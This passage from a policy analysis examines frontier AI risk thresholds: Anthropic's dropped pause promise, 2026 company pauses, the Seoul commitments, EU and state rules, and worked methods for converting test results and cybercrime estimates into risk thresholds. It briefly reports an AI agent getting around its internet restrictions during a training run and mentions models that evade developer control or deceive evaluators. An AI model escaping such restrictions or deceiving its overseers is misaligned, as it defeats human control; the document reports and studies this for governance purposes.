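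Karnofsky's remedy was to let a Risk Report conclude that risk is high without automatically stopping the company's work. He expects this to make it easier for the report's writers to be honest. An alternative was to keep the automatic stop and let someone else decide whether it applied. Karnofsky favours outside review but calls it experimental, because few organizations have both the expertise and enough distance from Anthropic's staff. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Anthropic must obtain an outside review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the research-automation threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, asks for one.

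### Would better science have saved the old policy?

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, but only the first is a problem with the science of measuring risk. The zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case that AI was risky, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone.

If a perfect test had shown that a model was over one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have known for certain that it needed protections it couldn't build in time. The old policy would have required it to stop, and its rivals would have carried on. Karnofsky thinks slowing down then would have been a bad idea, unless Anthropic could be sure that others would do the same or that its pause would move governments to act. In the introduction to version 3.4, Anthropic likewise attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which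 careless developers set the pace of development if careful ones pause.

A perfect test would still have been useful. It might have shown that the model was safe, and Anthropic could then have kept its promise without giving anything up. Or governments might have responded to a clear finding of danger by making everyone slow down, as Anthropic had originally hoped. But Anthropic also reports that government action has been slow and that attention has shifted to competitiveness and growth, which a better test would not necessarily have changed.

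Immature science is a good explanation of why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in 2024, but competition does more to explain why it dropped its promise to pause in 2026. Better science alone would probably not have saved that promise, so critics who attribute the whole rewrite to immature science are claiming too much.

### The same ignorance, different conclusions

Some people argue that because the science is immature, developers should slow down until they can show that the risk is low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doesn't believe that competent management and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful ones, and he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Others have argued since about 2023 that governments should limit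 the computation used in training, which officials could do without first building a science of dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky replies that he has seen almost no political appetite for such limits, though this doesn't settle whether they would be wise.

Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, objected in 2023 that company frameworks fell short of ordinary risk management. A conventional risk manager decides how much risk is acceptable, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and then chooses protections that bring the risk below the limit. A framework that starts with a model's abilities and a word such as "substantially" doesn't set the acceptable level of risk, on which everything else depends. In 2025, Campos and several colleagues proposed a framework that starts with a stated risk tolerance and links it to measurable signs of danger and of adequate protection.

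The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so a precise figure may be little more than someone's intuition. In 2025 they recommended policies that make society more resilient whichever forecast turns out to be right.

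Campos wants developers to use more numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the most important ones. Their argument is strongest against risk thresholds for extinction. A capability threshold doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction, though whoever sets it still has to judge which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter.

Another group concludes that governments should wait for evidence before regulating. An essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, answered this view in 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047 bill. It objects that the decisive evidence would be a catastrophe, so nobody wants to collect it. If-then commitments avoid this problem because testers can look for a dangerous capability before a catastrophe happens. But the essay also calls it premature to write particular commitments into law, since researchers know too little about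 which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and how to respond. It recommends requiring companies to make and keep commitments, and offering guidance on what those should contain. This approach would leave companies to choose the thresholds that bind them.

### Ambiguity also gives a company more discretion

Supporters of fixed thresholds reply that removing a threshold because the results are ambiguous leaves the company free to interpret them when it is most tempted to misuse that freedom.

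Defenders of fixed thresholds can also argue that a rule doesn't need mature science if it settles in advance who has to prove what. From October 2024, Anthropic required itself to show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Uncertainty therefore counted against the company, so the ASL-3 protections came into force before anyone had shown that they were needed. The rule was workable despite the poor science, but it became too burdensome once not knowing might mean a long pause.

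Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and then use its escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the open change because relying on the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. The clause was already broad, since from 2024 it let the company loosen its restrictions if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2023 policy had allowed this only in an extreme emergency.

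They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and defends the release anyway will attract less attention. They would have liked more promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releases above a certain capability level. Neither depends on a mature science of risk, and it is hard to see why competition would have ruled them out.

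### Did written thresholds cause the pauses of 2026?

The pauses of 2026 suggest that companies sometimes stop work even when no written threshold forces them to. If they never did, dropping thresholds would be very dangerous. Still, the pauses give little reason to rely on companies' discretion.

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August followed at least partly from its Critical threshold. The two-week pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in did not, because the thresholds in OpenAI's framework are based on a model's capabilities rather than on incidents. In September, OpenAI announced another pause covering training of its most capable models, after an agent had got around its internet restrictions during a training run. This pause also looks discretionary, because OpenAI tied it to an incident. But OpenAI had by then classified Astra as Critical, and its framework requires adequate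 safeguards during the development of such a model. The framework arguably required OpenAI to stop if the incident showed that those safeguards were inadequate, which was for OpenAI itself to judge.

In November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The article also reported that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay was proactive and that no incident had prompted it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he called the delays costly, and they came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. Anthropic is using the time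 to move technical staff to safety work and build better systems for protecting its model weights.

This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without having committed to do so. It also supports the critics who said that Anthropic would pause only when its leaders thought it was a good idea. Reuters reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so the same leaders will decide when to end it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The pauses of 2026 were mostly evidence that developers were willing to do this.

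Anthropic also adopted a new fixed rule. It won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on future models during the first 14 days after training. Anthropic can apply this rule without measuring how close the model is to danger, so the weakness of the tests hardly matters. But there is no scientific basis for choosing 14 days over 10 or 40.

### Three charges that evidence can test

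Critics often call early thresholds arbitrary, obsolete or falsely reassuring. These criticisms can express little more than dislike, but they can also be claims that might turn out to be wrong.

A threshold is arbitrary if the people who set it could have chosen a very different one for equally good reasons. One way to check is to give independent specialists the same threat model and the same limit on acceptable harm, and see whether they choose similar thresholds. Another is to ask whether the developer can trace its threshold back to an estimate of harm. The exact number may not matter much. If specialists choose thresholds between 40 and 50 and a model scores 55, they will still agree that the model is over the threshold.

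Critics are right to call a threshold or its test obsolete if it stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones before developers have had time to use it. Judging this requires knowing when a developer set the threshold, when models began to get full marks on the test, when the developer replaced either of them, and how long the protections took to build. A test that lasts six months is of little help in planning protections that take eighteen months to build. Frequent revision isn't enough to prove a threshold obsolete. Anthropic's changes to its research-automation threshold, for example, clarified what the company meant, and no model had made the threshold useless.

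Critics' most serious charge, and the hardest to test, is that fixed thresholds give false reassurance. The charge is correct if models below a threshold contribute to the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, or if developers neglect useful protections because a model is below it. A few years without a catastrophe would prove little, because catastrophes are rare. Better evidence would come from outside testers finding dangerous abilities that a developer missed, from incidents involving models the developer had cleared, and from comparing the protections on models just below a threshold with those on models just above it.

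## Who has defined intolerable risk since the 2024 Seoul commitments, and how?

A developer can base a threshold on an estimate of harm only if someone has decided how much harm is too much. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to make that decision by setting and publishing thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

In the text the UK government released, the companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and to monitor how close each model was to a breach. They would take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". A company would keep developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. If no protections could achieve that, it would not develop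 or deploy the model at all.

The companies could choose to base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, provided that someone could assess whether a model had breached them. A company could therefore meet the commitments without naming a probability or a number of deaths. It could also change its approach as the science developed, if it explained the change publicly. The commitments made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful, although Anthropic's policy did.

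### What companies and governments delivered

The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to keep some part of the promise.

By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had nothing on the list. Of the companies that signed later, Nvidia had published a framework, but 01.AI and Minimax had not.

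It is easier to check whether a company has published a framework than whether it has kept the rest of its Seoul promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that even the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has also described thresholds in softer terms than the Seoul commitments. Its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats a threshold as the point where risks "warrant deeper inspection" and, in some cases, stronger safeguards. A company that follows this definition may only have to run more tests when it reaches a threshold, whereas the Seoul commitments require it to reduce the risk or stop.

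Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They named models that could help non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* explained that the countries wanted proposals to discuss before the Paris summit. Experts in Paris were still discussing how to choose thresholds. The OECD's account of their session lists as open questions how to measure each type of threshold, how to build agreement, and what should happen when a model crosses one.

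### Four ways to describe too much risk

Most companies define intolerable risk by describing a capability in words. Google DeepMind, for instance, identifies foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets a Critical Capability Level at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Testers then know what to look for, but the company still has to judge which harms are severe.

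One of the company's definitions comes closer to a limit on harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" harm is harm that would not happen without the model. Because the harm is "expected", a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as 100 certain deaths, though many people would think the first is worse because it could destroy a whole town. The definition gives no figure for "severe", so a reader can't tell whether 100 expected deaths would be enough.

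Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company release a model that has reached one of the levels for misuse only if it judges that its protections have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". This test is circular unless something else defines "acceptable". The company considers how well the protections work, how widely it will release the model, how often similar harms have happened, and what other public models can do. If rival models are equally capable and poorly protected, it may conclude that its release adds little risk.

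That is a reasonable way to assess one release but a poor way to limit total risk. Suppose a careless company releases a model that adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Four other companies then release similar models, and each correctly says it has added almost nothing. None of the four has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 was acceptable. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the changes but criticised the company's continued reliance on its own judgement.

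American state laws set numerical thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as expert help with a weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

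None of these figures specifies an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Under California's definition, 60 deaths count as the same catastrophe whether a model has a 1 in 10 or a 1 in a billion chance of causing them. The law covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, which excludes far-fetched ones, but it doesn't define "material" numerically. Large developers still choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and the law requires them to describe those thresholds.

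The 50-person figure also puts an incident that kills 60 people in the same category as a pandemic that kills 60 million, though few people would accept the same probability for both. Koessler and colleagues point out that other industries usually avoid this problem by pairing several levels of harm with several probabilities. A full definition of intolerable risk needs at least one such pair. In 2024, they could find no AI company with clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm it would accept.

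### From a tolerated risk to a test result

Koessler and colleagues' method starts with a tolerated level of risk and works back to a capability threshold. The same analysis shows which protections would bring the risk back under that level.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how the method applies to novices who want to carry out a biological attack. The test is a laboratory study in which other novices work with a harmless organism.

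| Quantity | Invented value | Where the value would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated addition, from all AI models, to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people | 1 in 1,000 | A political decision |
| One model's share, if there are five similar models | 1 in 5,000 | A rule for dividing the total among developers |
| Serious attempts by people who would use the model | One every ten years | Intelligence services and records of past plots |
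| Permitted rise in each attempt's chance of success | 0.2 percentage points | Arithmetic: 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002 |
| Chance that a novice who can do the laboratory task could also do everything else the attack requires | 1 in 20 | The judgement of weapons specialists |
| Capability threshold: permitted uplift in the laboratory study | 4 percentage points | Arithmetic: 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

Suppose novices with the model complete the laboratory task 10 percentage points more often than novices with the internet alone. The model is over the threshold, so the developer can't release it without protections. If the developer adds a filter that stops nine out of ten attackers from getting help, the model will assist only one attempt every hundred years. The permitted uplift then rises to 40 points, and the developer can release the model with the filter. The developer needs good evidence that the filter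 stops nine out of ten attackers, but doesn't need a new estimate of how often terrorists try.

Only the limit in the top row is purely a choice of values. The rule for dividing it is partly a matter of fairness, and the remaining inputs are claims about the world, which may be badly wrong. The threshold without a filter falls from 4 points to 0.4 if attackers make an attempt every year, and rises to 40 if they make one every century. The calculation also assumes that the model helps only with the laboratory steps. If it also helps attackers acquire or release the organism, 4 points is too high.

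Even a correct threshold of 4 percentage points would be hard to use. If 5 per cent of novices succeed without the model, researchers would need more than 600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 9 per cent. A developer that wanted an answer before each release would have to use a quicker test, and would need another estimate to convert that test's score into uplift.

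This is why Koessler and colleagues want the risk threshold to inform the capability threshold without determining it. They still see advantages in stating the risk threshold, because it lets a company compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons when deciding where to spend money on safety, and change its protections without changing its goal. But the company has a reason to produce low estimates of risk. In the example, it could release the model with the 10-point uplift and no filter by deciding that attackers make an attempt every thirty years, which would raise the capability threshold to 12 points.

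### The Berkeley recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were more doubtful about deriving a threshold from probabilities. They warned that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe depend on debatable assumptions and, without guidance from regulators, may produce a very wide range of plausible answers instead of a clear threshold.

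Raman and colleagues recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety to allow for error, because they think governments and companies should prevent intolerable harms instead of responding after they happen. They say developers should compare each model with a suitable base case, such as what people could already do without it, to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one. Developers should estimate how likely and how severe each harm is where they can, and add qualitative judgements where they can't. They should also have to show that a model is safe, so that missing evidence counts against release.

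In the example with novices, lowering the threshold from 4 points to 2 would provide enough margin if the estimate of attempts were wrong by a factor of two. If it might be wrong by a factor of ten, the safe threshold would be 0.4 points, which no realistic study could detect. A margin of safety thus works well only when people have some idea of how large their errors are.

Raman and colleagues also define intolerable risk much more broadly than the companies do. A November 2024 draft covered only dangerous capabilities that malicious people could use. After workshops with people from industry, universities, government and civil society, they concluded that the most probable harm might be the cumulative effect of AI in important areas of life. Their final list has eight categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human oversight; persuasion and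 manipulation; deception; toxic content; discrimination; and socioeconomic disruption. They apply their principles in detail to weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation.

The broader list corrects a bias toward sudden catastrophes, which can let a company ignore serious harms that build up slowly. But thresholds for individual models are poorly suited to those harms. If a thousand employers use AI tools that each discriminate a little, the total effect could be intolerable even if no single model crosses a threshold. The definition also includes an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and people disagree about which changes are unwelcome. Raman and colleagues make specific recommendations for some outcomes, but they present their work as a template and leave the final red lines to others.

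### What the EU requires

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code makes deciding whether to accept a risk an explicit step. According to Raman and colleagues, the second draft, from December 2024, required developers to describe when they would stop because they couldn't keep a risk below "an unacceptable level".

The final code, from July 2025, is more detailed. For each of the main systemic risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It may add estimates of risk but doesn't have to. It must allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and protections, and explain why its chosen criteria make the risk acceptable. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

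The EU's code goes further than California's law, under which a developer mainly has to publish a framework and follow it. A signatory to the code must decide that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds, and give its reasons to the EU's AI Office. But the code does not set a tolerable probability or number of deaths, so two signatories could accept very different levels of risk and both provide a justification. How strict the code is in practice therefore depends largely on whether officials are willing to reject weak justifications.

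### Who may choose?

Companies know their models best, but they receive the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the risk. That is one reason to involve regulators, and Newman and colleagues also want academics and civil society to take part. They cite a survey in which AI experts rated intolerable-risk thresholds among the best measures against large-scale risks, though some added that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them. Newman and colleagues don't think industry associations qualify, because leading developers provide nearly all of the associations' funding.

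A national regulator can legitimately decide how much risk its own public will bear, but it has much less authority to decide for people elsewhere. The Seoul commitments give a role to a company's home government, but a pandemic or a runaway model wouldn't stay in that country. Kenya and Chile signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, but their citizens have no vote in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Shared thresholds would help, so the failure to produce them by the Paris summit matters.

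In late 2026 politicians and companies again discussed what level of risk is intolerable, but set no numerical thresholds. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes a critic from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who noted that the government had announced no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

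On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes to turn them into an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. The statement doesn't specify how likely a loss of control would have to be before a developer must stop. The UK AI Security Institute was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* notes that Donald Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails, which makes American support uncertain.

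Anthropic now wants the government to have the final say. In June it proposed an American agency that could block models posing "unacceptable risk", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei's proposals of 30 November again included government power to block unsafe models, as well as mandatory safety thresholds. Taking the decision away from the companies would answer part of the complaint about legitimacy, but the agency would still have to define "unacceptable". In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that good choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, and he gives no figure.

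Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose instead to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Under a ban, officials would not have to choose a tolerable probability, but they would still need a way to recognise such a system, preferably before anyone built it.

### Can the choice come before the science?

Even if a society doesn't know how to test an AI model, it can decide that it won't accept more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a particular catastrophe. At the Paris session, some experts said that AI was too new and too general for the precise limits used in aviation and nuclear power. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. America's nuclear regulator consulted the public on what risks to accept, and an AI regulator could do the same now.

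However, the risk people tolerate depends on what they get in return. They accept more risk from a medicine that cures cancer than from one that treats a minor ailment. Koessler and colleagues' trade-offs include the benefits of a model and the cost of protections, and both are uncertain for models that don't exist yet. Someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk in the hope of great medical advances may reasonably want a stricter limit if those advances don't arrive, or if a cheap filter removes most of the danger. An early choice of values should therefore be open to change for reasons like these, but not because a company's new model has exceeded the limit.

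Setting a numerical limit early can also mislead people. Participants in Paris warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. It can hide ignorance too, because a developer that announces a limit of 1 in 10,000 may seem able to measure risks that small. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A regulator could set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for those systems now and still be unable to tell whether a developer had met it. It would then have to decide whether to allow a model whose risk nobody can estimate. That decision is also a value judgement, and the regulator could make it in advance.

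## Are today's thresholds arbitrary?

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is slightly arbitrary, because 48 or 52 would do about as well. This matters little, because traffic engineers in another town would probably choose a similar limit for a similar street, and wouldn't double it after finding a small mistake in one traffic count. Police can also measure when a driver is over the limit, and faster cars injure people more badly.

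We can put the same four questions to a threshold for AI models:

- Would another competent team, given the same evidence, draw the line in about the same place?
- Does the line stay there if someone makes small changes to the assumptions behind it?
- Can outsiders tell when a model has crossed it?
- Do models above the line lead to more harm than models below it?

### Would another team draw the same line?

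The easiest way to look for agreement is to compare the wording of the companies' published thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues did for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The three companies don't agree on whether to have a threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, Google DeepMind had one in its September 2025 framework, and Anthropic has none.

OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, a model that makes large attacks on defended targets much easier. But the two companies could classify the same model differently, because OpenAI looks at what the model can do, while Google DeepMind looks at whether it adds enough expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Suppose a model can automate a kind of break-in that criminals can already buy cheaply from other criminals. It might meet OpenAI's definition but add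 too little harm to meet Google DeepMind's. Neither of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

The companies word their thresholds more similarly for basic help with biological weapons than for AI research, where the thresholds range from a doubling of the pace of progress to a fivefold increase. Similar wording is weak evidence of agreement, because two companies can both write "significant" and mean very different amounts. The companies also read each other's frameworks, and METR advised several of them, so similar phrases may come from copying. Different wording doesn't prove that the thresholds are arbitrary, because one company may be willing to accept more risk than another.

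Anterola and colleagues compared finished thresholds from companies that had started with different evidence and different aims. A better test would give separate teams the same evidence and the same limit on harm.

Another team can repeat a company's reasoning only if the company has written it down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked how much twelve companies had written down by scoring each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them.

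Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, so a second team trying to work out where the threshold should be would have no clear starting point.

A company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve companies would score 54 per cent overall. It would score 75 per cent on governance, where the current median is 20, but only 39 per cent on risk analysis, where the median is 17. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still in development. Companies could therefore improve their governance now, but because thresholds come from risk analysis, they may not yet be able to set well-founded ones.

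These scores record whether a company has made a commitment on paper, not how good the commitment is, whether the company keeps it, or how safe the company is. The scoring also involves subjective judgement. The study comes from SaferAI, and its criteria follow the framework proposed by Campos and colleagues, so a company that rejects that approach will score badly even if it has good reasons. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

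### Turning cyberattacks into dollars

To find out whether a threshold is sensitive to its assumptions, someone has to state the assumptions. Anterola and colleagues do this for cyberattacks with the formula for expected harm, writing N for attempts, P for the chance of success and h for the harm of a success. They apply it to each type of attack, once with AI and once without, and add up the differences:

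added harm = sum over all attack types of (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

They begin with the harm that cybercrime would do without AI, which they put at 500 billion dollars a year. The figure comes from a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with worldwide spending on security. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars. (Victims reported only 16.6 billion dollars of losses to the FBI in 2024, but most cybercrime never reaches the FBI.)

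Anterola and colleagues divide the 500 billion among ten types of attack. They then estimate what would happen if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They assume that AI leads to additional attacks with their own success rate, and that each successful attack does as much harm as before. Four of the ten types show how this works.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Additional attempts | Success rate of additional attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
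|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware and network takeovers at large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Compromise of a whole country's systems | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | About $2 million |

In the first row, 20 per cent of 80 million is 16 million more attempts. At a 12 per cent success rate, 1.92 million of these succeed, and at 10,000 dollars each they cost 19.2 billion dollars. All ten types together add 67.9 billion dollars a year.

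Most of these inputs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues chose the ten rows to add up to 500 billion dollars, so the division between common and rare attacks is an assumption. They also apply the higher success rates only to the additional attacks. If existing phishers used the model too and their success rate rose from 10 to 12 per cent, phishing alone would cost another 16 billion dollars a year.

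### Which conclusions survive different assumptions?

Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm with a reference line of $1 billion a year, an amount they take from the definition of a catastrophe in California's SB 53. They then multiply the added harm by a factor for how easily attackers could use the model under different release conditions. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for a model that anyone can download, because users can copy a downloadable model and remove its safeguards.

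| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the company's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
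| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Public access is far above the reference line in every column. It stays above the line even if defenders benefit from AI, which the main calculation doesn't include. If AI helps defenders cancel 75 per cent of the added harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, email fraud and simple malware, the total falls from 67.9 billion to 30.7 billion dollars. If they cancel all of it, 18.25 billion remains. Even if we combine that assumption with the lowest estimate of cybercrime, public access adds about 3.7 billion dollars a year.

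The exact level is much less certain. Uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime alone makes the figure for public access range from 13.6 to 135.8 billion dollars. Anterola and colleagues also have two estimates of how often AI-assisted attacks on large companies' networks succeed. The first is 60 per cent, based on Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts at the simulated network attack. The second is 8.4 per cent, which they get by multiplying the estimated chances of success at each step of an attack. They use the higher estimate and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower one would reduce the total to about 52 billion dollars, but the verdict would stay the same.

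The verdict for vetted users is uncertain because it depends almost entirely on the release multipliers. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting reduces the threat from the least skilled attackers to 0.1 per cent of its level under public access, from organised criminal groups to 0.9 per cent, and from the most capable states to 9 per cent. These figures are their own guesses, and they cite no source for them. If the true figures are all a little more than three times as high, vetted access also crosses the threshold at the central estimate of cybercrime.

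This gap is serious because a company with a powerful cyber model often chooses between releasing it publicly and limiting access to vetted users. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat their result as a target for auditors. Vetting and other safeguards would need to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. They don't claim that any company's safeguards achieve this.

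### The verdict on public access is too easy to reach

The conclusion about public access holds under so many changes partly because it hardly depends on what the model can do. The same calculation gives 49.9 billion dollars of added harm, almost fifty times the reference line, for a model that never completes the simulated attack. The calculation would therefore also have ruled out public access to some much less capable models.

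The main reason is the reference line. One billion dollars is only 0.2 per cent of the 500 billion lost to ordinary cybercrime in a year, so anything that increases those losses by that fraction will reach it. SB 53 also applies the figure to a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. A hundred thousand thefts of 10,000 dollars add up to a billion dollars, but few people would call them a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the line only as a rough point of comparison.

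If the calculation left out the common attacks, it would distinguish between models much better. A model that never completes the simulated attack would add about $0.25 billion and one at the level of Mythos Preview would add $18.25 billion, with the reference line between them. But this would only partly fix the problem, because most of the $18.25 billion would still come from attacks costing about $4 million each.

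Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the whole 32-step simulated attack. They base this threshold on the fact that no model did so before 2026, not on the dollar figures. They argue that people will find it harder to dispute the difference between never and sometimes succeeding than to dispute a success rate of, say, 5 per cent. That may make the threshold easier to agree on, but it doesn't show that harm rises sharply at that point.

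### How experts turn test scores into probabilities

Anterola and colleagues used their own guesses where a fuller analysis would have asked specialists. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to do that in six steps:

1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage if the attack works.
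3. Estimate these quantities without AI, using past incidents and crime statistics.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could do a particular test task.
6. Combine the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the resulting harm.

The fifth step links test scores to real-world risk. The experts see about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagine a model that can solve it more than nine times out of ten but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that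 range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios. Nine of the 43 invited specialists agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten quantities to estimate and five levels of difficulty, so each person could face 50 sets of estimates per round.

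Because the work took so long, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts for the other eight scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### How far did the experts disagree?

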